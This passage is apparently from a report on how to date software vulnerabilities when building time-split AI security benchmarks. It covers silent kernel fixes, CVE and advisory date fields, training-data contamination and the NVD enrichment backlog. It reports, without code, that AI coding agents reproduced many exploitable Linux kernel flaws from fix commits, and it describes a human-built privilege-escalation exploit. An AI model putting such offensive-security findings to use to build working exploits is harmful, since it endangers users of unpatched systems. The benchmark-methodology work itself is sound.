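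In other cases, the developers did not know they had fixed a vulnerability. Arnold and colleagues studied how often this happened in the Linux kernel. They found the patch for each of the 218 kernel CVEs from 2006 to 2008 and measured the "impact delay", the time from the patch's entry into mainline or a stable branch to the assignment of the CVE number. Obtaining a number normally took less than a working day, so a long delay suggested that nobody had recognised the security problem when the patch went in.

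The delay exceeded two weeks for 56 of the CVEs (26%), four weeks for 38 (17%) and eight weeks for 31 (14%). On any day in 2007, between 6 and 16 kernel bugs had a public fix but a security impact that nobody had yet announced. Red Hat did not treat such fixes as urgent. Of the 30 bugs with the longest delays, 24 affected its kernels, and it fixed none of those 24 until the security impact was known.

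Attackers sometimes exploit a bug before anyone has labeled it a security bug. In November 2003, an intruder broke into Debian project servers through a kernel bug that had had a patch available for eight weeks. Few administrators had installed the patch because nobody had classified the bug as a security issue.

Arnold and colleagues also tried to find such a bug themselves. Within a few hours of reading fixes to a 2008 version of the kernel, they found a commit from February 2008 that had no CVE and no record of any security consequence. After a few more hours, they had an exploit that gave any user full control of the machine. They reported the flaw in January 2009, and it became CVE-2009-0024. A benchmark split by CVE date would date this flaw almost a year after its fix.

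Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, has said that kernel fixes precede their CVE identifiers by about 100 days on average. An average like this may combine many short delays with a few long ones. In the data from 2006 to 2008, about three quarters of the CVEs had a delay of two weeks or less, while a minority took months.

The Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own CVEs in February 2024. According to the kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, the team in charge looks for potential security fixes during the normal stable release process. It assigns a CVE automatically only after a fix is available and a stable version contains it, then announces the CVE on a public mailing list. Anyone who needs an identifier before there is a fix can ask the team for one from a reserved batch.

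For a kernel CVE assigned through the automatic route, the fix is therefore always public before the CVE. The procedure doesn't limit the gap between them. The patch first has to move from mainline into a stable version, and the team then has to notice that it may matter for security. According to the documentation, the team sometimes misses fixes and invites users to point them out, so a CVE can arrive long after its patch. A benchmark builder who dates kernel tasks by their CVE records will date nearly all of them too late.

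The same procedure makes the error easier to correct than in most projects. The team tracks each CVE by the commit identifier of the original fix, so a benchmark builder can look up that commit and search the mailing-list archive for the patch. The builder has less need to guess which of several changes removed the flaw.

The team also assigns a CVE to any bug fix it identifies as potentially relevant to security, because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and this is often not evident when a developer fixes it. Many kernel CVEs describe bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable. Benchmark builders who need a working proof of concept have to select from these CVEs, and often prefer flaws with a known exploit.

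### How much an early commit gives away

A public fix matters for a time split only if its contents would help a model with the task. Pu and colleagues provide some evidence with K-REPRO, a system that gives an AI agent the fix commit for a Linux kernel flaw and has it try to write a program that triggers the flaw. The agent can read the kernel's source code and run the last version before the fix in a virtual machine, but it cannot search the internet.

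Pu and colleagues took their 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. Every flaw was therefore exploitable, which makes the set more serious than kernel CVEs in general. They read the fix commit messages and sorted them by how much they disclosed. They then compared results across these groups for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, a family of coding models from late 2025.

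| What the commit message disclosed | Commits | Flaws reproduced by the stronger model | Flaws reproduced by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a bug that someone could trigger | 13 | 6 (46%) | 3 (23%) |
| A bug, but no steps to trigger it | 79 | 44 (56%) | 38 (48%) |
| A bug and the steps to trigger it | 8 | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) |

Both models did better when the message disclosed more. The first and last groups are small, so one or two different results would change their percentages considerably, and the flaws in the three groups may differ in difficulty. Still, the stronger model reproduced almost half of the flaws whose messages did not mention a bug. For the flaws it reproduced, the changed lines and surrounding code were enough, so a vague message offered limited protection.

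Each flaw took the stronger model 19 minutes and cost about $4 on average, including failed attempts. The model reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in its first run, and repeated attempts raised the total to 64. Flaws that depend on the precise timing of several operations were harder, and it reproduced only 7 of 24 in the first run. Newer models would probably do better on the same commits.

These results show how much information a fix gives an agent that has it at hand and knows it removes a vulnerability. A model that saw the same commit in training had neither advantage. The kernel takes in more than 10,000 patches per development cycle, and nothing may have marked this one as important at the time of training. The model would have to remember the change and connect it with the task months later. K-REPRO does not measure how often that happens, although Pu and colleagues do compare the agents'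 scores on flaws from before and after the models' cutoff.

In a patching task, the commit is more or less the answer, whether or not its message mentions security. A model could also reproduce the fix from memory without having seen the commit, if it was trained on any later version of the file or on copies of the corrected code in other projects.

If the task is to find the flaw, a model that remembers the corrected file might identify a check missing from the version it is given, even if its training data never described the missing check as a vulnerability. A silent fix could therefore reveal the answer almost as fully as a labelled one, though the model would have to recall the file in some detail.

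For a reproduction task, the commit usually reveals less, since 92 of the 100 kernel commit messages did not describe how to trigger the flaw. Some projects include with the fix a test that the old version fails, which is close to a proof of concept. Without such a test, the model still has to do most of the work, and the most useful material may become public well after the fix. KernelCTF, for example, releases the exploit code for many of its flaws only after a grace period. A model whose cutoff falls between the fix and the exploit's release could have seen only the fix.

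## When the vulnerability is announced: advisory and CVE publication dates

A public fix may give no hint that it concerns security, but an announcement makes this clear and usually names the affected versions and describes what an attacker could do. People often call the day of the announcement the "disclosure date", but they may mean any of seven dates: when a vendor issued an advisory, when someone posted to a mailing list, when an advisory was published on GitHub, when GitHub later reviewed it, when the CVE record was published, when the flaw became public according to a separate date in that record, or when the NVD added its copy. These dates often fall within a day of each other but can be months apart.

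### Advisories from vendors, projects and GitHub

A vendor's advisory is dated to the day the vendor published it, and a flaw in widely shared software often has many advisories because each company that ships the component writes its own. OSV's *Openssh* (2024), the OSV database's entry for the OpenSSH flaw CVE-2024-6387, has a publication date of 1 July 2024. It also lists related notices from the Linux distributions AlmaLinux and SUSE, and one SUSE notice appears, from its number, to have come out in 2025. A benchmark builder who used that notice's date would place the disclosure at least six months too late.

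Even a single vendor can publish two dates for the same flaw. Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, provides a PublicDate for "when the flaw became public". In a different file format, it gives an initial release date, the day Red Hat first published information on the CVE. If someone else announced the flaw first, the initial release date will be later than the PublicDate.

Open-source projects often announce flaws on a mailing list, as the Linux kernel's CVE team does. A post in a public archive is good evidence of when the announcement first appeared, because subscribers received their own copies at the time. Web advisories are easier to revise, and some show only the date of the latest revision.

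Maintainers can publish an advisory on their project's GitHub page, and the GitHub Advisory Database can hold an entry that links to it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for global security advisories*, the documentation for programs that query the database, lists five dates for each entry: when it was published, last updated, reviewed by GitHub, published in the NVD and withdrawn. In the documentation's invented example, GitHub published and reviewed the advisory on 23 March 2023, two days before the NVD published it.

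Of these five, the publication date is the natural one to compare with a model's knowledge cutoff. The review date shows only when GitHub checked the entry, and Menasché (2026) found that GitHub tends to review advisories from a project's own page sooner than those that appeared first in the NVD. According to Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*, GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, or about 8%. GitHub's query service returns only reviewed advisories by default, so a builder who keeps that setting will miss most of the database.

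The NVD date in GitHub's data can also be missing. Docs.rs' *openapi-github 0.1.0*, which documents a programming library for GitHub, notes that GitHub fills in this field only in some cases, so an empty field doesn't show that the NVD has no record of the flaw.

### The publication dates in a CVE record

The CVE Program's schema, the specification for machine-readable CVE records, defines datePublished as the date and time the record first appeared in the CVE List. This is what most people mean by a CVE's publication date. The programme's software controls the field, so the date doesn't depend on a CNA recalling it correctly.

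The schema also has a field called datePublic, for the day someone disclosed the vulnerability publicly, "if known". By definition, this field is the closest to the earliest public date. But it is optional, and its accuracy depends on what the CNA knew and what it counted as disclosure. A CNA could reasonably enter the date of the advisory even if the fix had already been in a public repository for months. The programme also lets some other organisations add information to a record, including their own datePublic, so one record may contain two.

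A CNA can give more detail in the timeline, an optional list of dated events. The schema allows any "significant events" about the vulnerability or changes to the record, and the CNA describes each one in its own words. Red Hat, for example, uses "Reported to Red Hat" and "Made public". A program that searches for those phrases would miss the same events if another CNA worded them differently.

The NVD has its own publication date, which *Vulnerabilities*, the guide to its query service, defines as the date and time when the CVE was published to the NVD. Since the NVD normally copies a new record within an hour, this date usually matches datePublished, except when the copy happens just after midnight. A bigger risk is that a builder will mistakenly filter by when records last changed, which the service also allows, and collect old flaws with recently edited records. The OSV entry for the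 OpenSSH flaw, for example, shows a modification on 1 October 2026, more than two years after its publication.

Publication dates are less reliable for the oldest records. In notes on an earlier download format, the CVE Program warned that dates from before 2006 could be missing or estimated from change logs kept at Purdue University. This affects studies of disclosure lag that go back to the programme's early years, but hardly any benchmark of recent flaws.

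For recent records, the CVE Program's rules require a CNA to make sure that a public reference to the vulnerability exists by the time the record appears, and the record must not be the only initial disclosure. If CNAs follow these rules, datePublished is never earlier than the date the vulnerability first became public, so a flaw whose record was published before a model's cutoff was also public before the cutoff. Publication dates can therefore only make a flaw look too new, while reservation dates can err in both directions.

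The public reference can be a source code change instead of a written advisory. CIRCL's *Integer Truncation on SQLite* (2025), a copy of a record held by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, covers CVE-2025-6965, a flaw in the database software SQLite. Google, the CNA, published the record on 15 July 2025. Google's part of the record has only one reference, a link to a change in SQLite's source code. If Google followed the rule, the change must have been public by 15 July, but the record's date doesn't show how much earlier the change appeared.

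### One record, field by field

CVE-2024-49394 is a flaw in the email programs Mutt and NeoMutt. Their cryptographic signatures did not cover the In-Reply-To header, which connects a reply to the message it answers. Red Hat was the CNA. The table lists the dates from CIRCL's copy of the CVE record, *Mutt* (2024).

| Entry in the record | Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| dateReserved | 14 October 2024, 17:56 | Red Hat reserved the identifier |
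| Timeline, "Reported to Red Hat" | 11 November 2024, 00:00 | Red Hat received a report |
| Timeline, "Made public" | 11 November 2024, 00:00 | The flaw became public, by Red Hat's account |
| datePublished | 12 November 2024, 02:07 | The record appeared in the CVE List |
| dateUpdated | 21 November 2025, 06:57 | Someone last changed the record |

The "Made public" entry and datePublished agree closely. They fall on different days, but 02:07 UTC on 12 November was still the evening of 11 November in New York. Red Hat entered midnight for both timeline events, probably because it recorded only the day. The gap between the announcement and the record could have been from a few minutes to 26 hours.

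The reservation date is harder to explain, because it comes four weeks before the report to Red Hat. Red Hat may have reserved the identifier in advance and assigned it to this flaw later. Or the "report" date may be when someone opened a ticket for a flaw that someone at the company already knew about. The schema also has a dateAssigned field for the day a CNA assigned an identifier to a vulnerability, and CNAs can remove this kind of doubt by filling it in.

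For a model with a cutoff of 31 October 2024, the reservation date would put the Mutt flaw among the tasks the model could have seen, while the "Made public" entry and datePublished would both put it after the cutoff. The table doesn't show when the developers of Mutt or NeoMutt changed their code, so a builder would still have to look for an earlier public fix.

The NVD's publication date would normally also be 12 November, but it would be a copy and so add no independent evidence. The date in OSV's entry for the OpenSSH flaw is probably a copy too, since the entry lists a file in the CVE List as its source.

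Other Red Hat records have larger gaps. According to the timeline in CIRCL's *Operator* (2023), CVE-2023-4066, a flaw that exposed passwords in a configuration file, was reported on 21 July 2023 and made public on 23 August. The record appeared five weeks later, on 27 September. For a model with a cutoff of 31 August, the "Made public" entry would place the flaw before the cutoff, while datePublished would place it after. In this case, a builder can find the earlier date in the record itself, without searching the project's history.

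### Identifiers in public use before their records

Sometimes an advisory uses a CVE identifier before the CVE record is published, while the official entry still shows only the word RESERVED. SUSE created its page *CVE-2024-22032* (2024) on 9 May 2024, though it may not have been public then, and last changed it on 11 July. The page lists the flaw as important and resolved, but the text it displays from the CVE List still describes the identifier as reserved.

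CVE Program (2020) set out a policy on these "Reserved but Public" identifiers to make sure that CNAs publish their records. MITRE's form for reporting them, *RBP Reporting*, attributes the gap to a publication delay by the CNA and collects the URL where someone has used the identifier. A benchmark builder needs the same URL, because the page may have an earlier date than the eventual record.

Some of these delays are part of how a CNA works. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, publishes an identifier in its own entry as soon as it reserves it. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*, the details may take several hours to reach the CVE and NVD websites. A delay of a few hours will rarely change the result of a time split.

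Longer delays can happen when nobody passes on the news. Jericho (2021) explained in *The Rundown* that a CNA might fail to notify MITRE after a disclosure, or MITRE might overlook the notice. The problem was more common when MITRE had given the identifier to an individual researcher, who might publish the flaw without telling MITRE. The programme has changed since then, but a similar gap remains in its current rules. A CNA "should", but is not required to, publish the record within 72 hours of learning that someone else has disclosed the identifier.

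If someone announces a flaw before it has an identifier, the process can take longer. The CNA with the most suitable scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign one and has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't reply, its supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, has up to another 72 hours to have someone else assign an identifier. About six days can pass after the request even if everyone meets the deadlines.

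What a model could learn during such a gap depends on how much detail was public. An identifier with a severity rating would be almost useless for finding or exploiting a flaw, but a full advisory that names the affected function and includes an example attack could be as useful as anything that later appears in the CVE record.

### Attacks before the record

Attackers may use a flaw before anyone announces it. This doesn't necessarily put the flaw in a model's training data, since an attacker who keeps the method secret may leave nothing for the public to read. But if an exploit or a news report with technical details was published before the announcement, a benchmark builder should use that earlier date as the date the flaw became public.

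If a flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the NVD's data include the date CISA added it. A catalogue date before the CVE's publication date is a clear sign that the CVE record came late. A later catalogue date doesn't rule out attacks before the CVE was published, because it marks when CISA listed the flaw, not when it was first attacked. The CVE schema also has a field for information about exploits, but it is free text, so it contains a date only if the CNA wrote one.

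### Records that arrive late

A CVE record can also appear long after the flaw it describes became public. CIRCL's *Ruby* concerns CVE-2025-0306, a flaw that exposes the programming language Ruby to the Marvin attack, in which an attacker learns about encrypted data by measuring small differences in timing. The record's timeline dates "Made public" to 24 June 2024, but the identifier belongs to 2025. If Red Hat followed the usual numbering rules, it either reserved the identifier or published the record in 2025, so the record came out at least six months after the flaw became public.

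The delay can last years. Sridharkumar and colleagues traced one record to a public fix almost four years older, and the CVE Program has noted that it frequently adds entries from previous years. A search for newly published records will return some old flaws, which can't be distinguished from new ones by datePublished. A datePublic or "Made public" entry may show the difference, but only if the CNA has filled it in correctly.

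Even a correct publication date may not settle how new a task is to a model. The OpenSSH flaw, CVE-2024-6387, is a regression: a later change brought back a problem the developers had already fixed, CVE-2006-5051. A model with a cutoff in early 2024 could not have been trained on the July 2024 advisory, but it could have been trained on material about the 2006 flaw, which had been public for years. If the task were to find the flaw in OpenSSH's code, training on material about the older one could help a great deal.

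### Duplicates, rejected records and advisories without a CVE

One vulnerability can receive two CVE identifiers if two CNAs handle the same report or two researchers find the flaw separately. When a CNA discovers the duplication, it can merge the assignments and must reject any published record that has become redundant. Under the rules, it should consider each record's publication date and how widely people use each identifier, but it does not have to keep the older one.

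Suppose one CNA publishes a record in February and another publishes a duplicate in June. The CNAs later keep the June identifier because more advisories use it. The flaw then appears to postdate a model's April cutoff, even though a description of it was public in February. A benchmark builder can catch this by comparing tasks' fix commits or affected functions as well as their identifiers.

The NVD keeps records that a CNA has rejected. According to NIST, it removes the associated analysis and replaces the description with an explanation of the rejection. The NVD's query service returns these records by default, so a benchmark builder has to filter them out. A CNA may also reject a record after a benchmark is finished, perhaps because further work has shown that there was never a vulnerability, and old copies of the benchmark would still include the task.

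CNAs can also split one record into several, and the new identifiers get new publication dates. Something similar can happen when a patch leaves part of a flaw open, because the CNA may assign a new identifier instead of using the existing one. A benchmark could then date the remaining flaw after a model's cutoff even though its training data covered the original flaw and the failed fix. The remaining flaw is new in a sense, but a model that retained that information would have much less to discover.

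Some vulnerabilities have an advisory but no CVE. CNAs "should", but are not required to, assign an identifier when they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is or will be public. The CVE programme also excludes flaws deliberately built into software for teaching or research. A benchmark drawn only from the CVE List will miss vulnerabilities without a CVE. One drawn from GitHub or OSV can include them, but it needs a different date for those tasks because they have no datePublished.

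A CNA may assign a CVE identifier to a flaw after the original advisory was published. A benchmark builder who prefers CVE dates wherever they exist would then replace the advisory date with the later CVE date, which can make the task look newer. Keeping both dates and using the earlier one avoids this mistake.

### The argument for a disclosure clock

The CVE's disclosure date is sometimes a better choice than the date of the fix commit, even though CVE records can be late in many ways. In *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) give a good reason to use it. They were training a detector on examples that people had already labelled as vulnerable or fixed, and they wanted to test it as a security team would use it, on flaws disclosed after its training.

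They used phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and CVEfixes, a data set that links CVE records to fix commits. They took two versions of the affected function from each fix and labelled the one before the change "vulnerable" and the one after it "fixed". They sorted these functions by the CVE's disclosure date into 42 two-month windows from 2018 to 2024. Then they fine-tuned the model on the data from one window and tested it on the next.

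Dou and colleagues call this a "disclosure-clock" protocol. They object to commit dates because a commit often comes weeks or months before the disclosure, when practitioners don't yet know that the old code was vulnerable. Training a detector on that example before the disclosure gives it information from the future.

Suppose a project commits a fix on 10 March and a CNA publishes the CVE record on 20 May. If the testers use the commit date, both versions of the function go into the March–April window with their labels. A detector trained at the end of April then learns that the old version was vulnerable three weeks before the public announcement. If the testers use the disclosure date, the example goes into the May–June window and can serve as a test. A security team building a detector in April would have had the code but no reason to include this function among its known vulnerabilities.

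This argument is sound for fine-tuning on labelled CVE data. The detector learns from the label, so the relevant date is when someone could first have known it. A public commit with a vague message doesn't provide that label.

Even here, the CVE record is sometimes too late. An earlier advisory, mailing-list post or public commit naming the CVE would already have given practitioners the label. Dou and colleagues describe CVEfixes as finding fixes through references to CVE identifiers in commit messages or issue trackers. If a developer pushed a commit naming the CVE before the CNA published the record, anyone following the project could have seen that the change fixed a vulnerability. Under the disclosure clock, the labels for these examples become available later than a careful security team could have used them. This makes the test stricter than necessary but doesn't leak future information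 into the fine-tuning data.

### What a disclosure date cannot show about pretraining

The argument doesn't rule out that the code was in the model's pretraining data. Pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning in which a developer trains the model on a large body of text and often code, needs no vulnerability labels. In the March-to-May example, the data for a model pretrained on public repositories up to 30 April could already include both versions of the function.

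Dou and colleagues also remove duplicate functions from their data, so that an identical function cannot appear in both a training window and a later test window. Duplicates arise when developers copy a fix to older versions or when other people copy the repository. To find them, Dou and colleagues remove spaces and comments, compare the remaining text and keep only the earliest copy of each function. This has no effect on the data phi-2 was trained on before the experiment began.

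By the time Microsoft released phi-2 in December 2023, 35 of the 42 windows had closed. Most of the functions in the experiment could therefore have been public before the model's pretraining ended. The disclosure dates do not show whether the functions were in its training data.

Some evidence suggests that phi-2 did not learn the answers from pretraining alone. Without fine-tuning, it typically scored 50 to 55% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a detector identifies vulnerable functions and fixed ones. Random guessing would score about 50%. But a model can recognise code from pretraining without being able to label it correctly. The low initial score therefore doesn't rule out that fine-tuning taught phi-2 to connect that familiarity with a label, for instance if its pretraining data contained many more copies of the vulnerable version than of the fixed one.

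The risk affects the overall scores more than the comparison between training methods. Fine-tuning on one window at a time gave a macro-F1 of 0.651, while the best method, which also reused selected examples from earlier windows, reached 0.667. Both methods started from the same pretrained model, phi-2, so prior exposure to the code would probably have helped both. The difference of 0.016 can still be a fair measure of how the methods compare, even if both scores are higher than they would be on functions that were not in phi-2's pretraining data.

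## NVD enrichment dates and the backlog that began in 2024

After the NVD copies a CVE record, NIST's analysts may add data to it, and the date they finish becomes part of the record's history. The analysts generally kept up with new records until early 2024. They then fell tens of thousands behind, and in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every record. The backlog can affect which vulnerabilities a benchmark includes, though not when they became public. A builder who selects tasks by severity or affected product may need data that the analysts have not added yet, or never will.

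### What the analysts add

The analysts read the links in a CVE record, along with anything else that is public at the time. According to NIST, they then add:

- a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)
- a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which classifies the cause of the flaw
- a statement of the affected products and versions, in a machine-readable naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE)
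- tags on the record's links, such as "Patch" or "Vendor Advisory".

The US Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) estimates that analysts spend about 80% of their time on the severity score and the product statement. The product statement, which analysts write by hand, is the slower of the two, and it takes even longer if the product is missing from NIST's dictionary of standard names.

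NVD analysts work from public material, so any flaw was public by the day they finished enriching it. For a time split, that date is a very loose upper bound on when the flaw became public, because the description, the fix and even an exploit may have been available for months by then.

### Status labels and the last-modified date

Each NVD record has a status that shows how far its analysis has progressed. NIST renamed several statuses in April 2026, but its query service still returns the old names. The table follows NIST's *Vulnerability Status*.

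| Status on the website | Name in the query service | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Received | The NVD has recently copied the record |
| Awaiting Enrichment | Awaiting Analysis | NIST intends to enrich the record |
| Undergoing Enrichment | Undergoing Analysis | Analysts are working on it |
| Enriched | Analyzed | Analysts have finished |
| Modified After Enrichment | Modified | Someone changed the record after the analysts finished |
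| Not Scheduled | Deferred | NIST has no current plan to enrich it |
| Rejected | Rejected | The CVE Program has rejected the record |

Records can skip some of these statuses. Under the current policy, many go from "Received" to "Not Scheduled" and stay there unless someone asks NIST to enrich them.

The last-modified date shows when any part of the record last changed. The analysts' work can change it, but so can a CNA that corrects a link or rewords a description, because the NVD automatically refreshes its copy. The date became even less informative in November 2024, when the NVD began to import scores, weakness types and links from more organisations. On its *National Vulnerability Database* page, NIST warned users to expect a "large shift" in the number of modifications, and more frequent updates from then on.

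The NVD publishes a change history for every record, which benchmark builders can use to find out when the record was enriched. They can also use it to see what the record contained on the day a benchmark was built, which may differ from the current version.

### Severity scoring before the backlog

*A Look at the Time Delays in CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (Ruohonen, 2018) gives the best earlier account of these delays. Ruohonen downloaded the NVD's archive in September 2017 and counted the days between each CVE's publication in the NVD and the creation of its severity score. He removed records without a score and 1,375 whose score appeared to predate publication, which left 88,090.

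Half of the CVEs had a score by the day after publication. Some of the others took a decade or more to get one, and the standard deviation of the delays was over a year. Most of the long delays were for older CVEs, and delays shrank steadily over the years even as the number of CVEs grew. Ruohonen speculates that NIST had been going back to add CVSS version 2 scores to old records and had mostly finished.

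He also tested whether some kinds of flaw took longer to score than others. The details of the score correlated with the delay, but the relationship almost vanished once he accounted for the year of publication. By 2017, there was no reason to think severe flaws received their scores sooner or later than mild ones. A benchmark builder who filtered by NVD severity in those years would have lost few recent records, and the losses would have been nearly unrelated to severity.

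Ruohonen was less confident about earlier periods. Many CVEs published between 2000 and 2007 would still have lacked a score in the late 2000s, and he warned that excluding them could have biased the results of a study done then. Missing scores became a problem again in 2024.

Ruohonen also compared the scoring dates with the last-modified dates and found that they matched in about a quarter of cases. Many records had changed again after being scored. In 187 cases the score was newer than the last-modified date, which should be impossible if that date reflects every change. The last-modified date is therefore a poor substitute for the scoring date too.

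### How the backlog formed

NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment. In January 2021 a larger company bought that contractor, which made it ineligible for renewal because the contract was reserved for small businesses. The US Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that NIST's managers knew of the problem by July 2022 but had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024, after which enrichment almost stopped.

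The NVD was also short of money. CISA had contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the NVD's budget, but did not renew this support for 2024. NIST's leaders moved funds to a new contract only after enrichment had been nearly halted for more than a month.

NIST acknowledged a "growing backlog" on 25 April 2024, which it attributed to the rising number of vulnerabilities and "a change in interagency support". It did not mention the contract. On 29 May it announced that it had hired outside help. It expected to return to its old pace within a few months and to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September.

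The target was unrealistic from the start. About 13,000 records were waiting at the beginning of June, and more arrived every day. The Office of Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 records a month to finish on time. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the auditors estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have processed only about 5,300. The new team did not finish training until November.

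On 13 November, NIST acknowledged that its estimate had been "optimistic". It said it now had a full team of analysts, who were processing all new records as they came in. It said the older records were delayed because data from outside contributors came in a format it could not import efficiently.

CISA was the most important of these contributors. It had started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, and NIST had displayed its severity scores and weakness types since July. But according to the auditors, NIST would not use CISA's data to complete its own analysis until March 2025, because its internal system would have presented the data as the work of an NVD analyst. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work between May 2024 and December 2025.

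NIST kept pace only briefly. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVEs for that year, about 6,000 more than NIST enriched. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000, twice its size when NIST promised to clear it.

### "Deferred" and "Not Scheduled"

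On 2 April 2025, NIST announced that it would mark a large group of records "Deferred". When it abolished the label a year later, it moved all of these records to "Modified After Enrichment", which means analysts had already enriched them once. NIST had only put off reanalysing them after later changes, so they were not part of the backlog in the usual sense.

The larger change came on 15 April 2026. NIST explained that CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that those for the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. It would still add every CVE to the NVD, but would give priority in enrichment to three groups. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists them:

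- flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems, web browsers, network and security tools, remote-access programs and backup software.

NIST marks every other record "Not Scheduled". It did the same to every backlogged record that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026, although it may return to some of these as resources allow. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one, and now reanalyses a modified record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its earlier work.

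At a conference on the day of the announcement, Harold Booth of NIST explained the reason, saying that with current methods "this is just something we can't keep up with".

The change made the label "Deferred" ambiguous in the query service. In data downloaded before April 2026, it can mean that analysts had enriched a record and someone later modified it. In newer data, it stands for "Not Scheduled" and usually means that nobody at NIST has analysed the record. A benchmark builder who combines old and new downloads and drops every "Deferred" record would exclude different kinds of records from each.

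The label probably also explains a puzzling drop in the NVD's public counts. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, copied the figures from the NVD's dashboard over several weeks. On 15 April the dashboard listed 123,755 records as "Not Scheduled", more than a third of all CVEs since 1999. The number then fell in steps of just under 20,000 to 46,788 on 7 May. Jericho could find no category that accounted for the missing 76,967 records.

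NIST had most likely moved them to "Modified After Enrichment", a category Jericho had set aside as irrelevant. NIST had announced that it would move the old "Deferred" records there in batches, and the steps look like those batches. If so, the 15 April figure greatly overstates the number of records that NIST had never enriched. The 7 May figure is closer, though it may still include records that NIST had yet to move.

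The auditors found that the dashboard's counts of new records and records under analysis were wrong from at least March to July 2025. Their own count of 27,000 is better evidence because it comes from the NVD's underlying data, but it stops at the end of 2025.

### The audit and what followed

The inspector general's report came out on 26 May 2026, six weeks after the new policy. It examined 226 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST had not yet analysed. Of these, 34% waited more than one weekday for enrichment. Under the new policy, NIST aims to enrich such flaws within one business day, according to ITPro's *NIST is overhauling the National Vulnerability Database due to skyrocketing reports* (2026).

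NIST accepted all six recommendations, including one for a backlog plan with a target date. Its lawyers nevertheless called the draft unfair and incomplete, arguing that the auditors had ignored a legal requirement for NIST to score the severity of flaws in open-source software. The US Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General replied that the law requires a severity measure but does not prescribe CVSS or a calculated score.

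Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reported that NIST had until 25 July to submit an action plan. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD for a time of AI-driven vulnerability research, with responses due by 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

The auditors had projected more than 60,000 CVEs for 2026, and an engineer at Cisco had predicted 70,135. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 from January to October, which already exceeds both full-year forecasts. Unless NIST has become much faster, the share of new records without enrichment has probably grown since April.

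### A delay in analysis is not a delay in publication

Suppose a CNA publishes a CVE record on 10 March 2024. The NVD copies the record, including its description and links, within the hour, but NVD analysts do not enrich it until 2 December. In the meantime, anyone can read about the flaw or collect the page as training data. A tester who dated the flaw by its enrichment would wrongly count it as unseen for a model with a training cutoff of 30 June 2024.

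Few builders would choose the enrichment date on purpose, but they could use it by accident, for example by collecting the records that the NVD has most recently marked "Analyzed". During the backlog, such a search would have returned many flaws that had been public for months. Using the publication date avoids this error, but *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports a separate fault in the CVE List's own data.

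For six days in May 2024, the NVD was late in copying records as well as in analysing them. The CVE Program introduced a new version of its record format on 8 May, and the NVD could not process records in that format until 14 May. A record published in between could have an NVD publication date up to six days later than its date in the CVE List. This error is small and unrelated to the lack of analysts, but it falls inside CVE-Bench's sampling window.

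### Filters that drop unenriched records

The backlog has a greater effect on which flaws a builder finds. NVD analysts fill in the fields for many of the properties that make a good task, such as high severity, a particular type of weakness or an available patch. A pipeline that requires one of those fields silently discards records that lack it. How many it loses depends on how often someone else supplies the same information.

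| Field a pipeline might require | Other sources | What happens to a record NIST has not enriched |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | Many CNAs; CISA for records without one | Kept if the pipeline accepts scores from any source |
| Weakness type | CNAs and CISA | Kept if the pipeline accepts types from any source |
| Product statement (CPE) | Some vendors; CISA only from May to December 2024 | Usually lost |
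| "Patch" tag on a link | The CVE record has the link, but NVD analysts add the tag | Lost, unless the pipeline examines the links themselves |

The backlog affects severity scores least, because nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVE records included a score as of August 2025. However, when the NVD started to display CISA's scores in July 2024, NIST noted that its older download files would not contain them. Two benchmark builders applying the same severity threshold on the same day could therefore get different samples if they read from different NVD sources.

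Mixing severity scores from several sources adds another problem, because people often disagree about severity. The Office of Inspector General had its own security specialists score 69 vulnerabilities, with two people scoring each one. The two made identical choices for only 8 (12%). The test probably overstates the disagreement among professional scorers, since NVD analysts train for months and check one another's work. Different choices can also lead to the same score. Still, a flaw close to a threshold might fall above or below it depending on who scored it.

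Product filters are the most exposed to the backlog, because NIST has been the only government source of CPE statements since December 2024. A benchmark builder can avoid this problem by taking the product's name from the CVE record.

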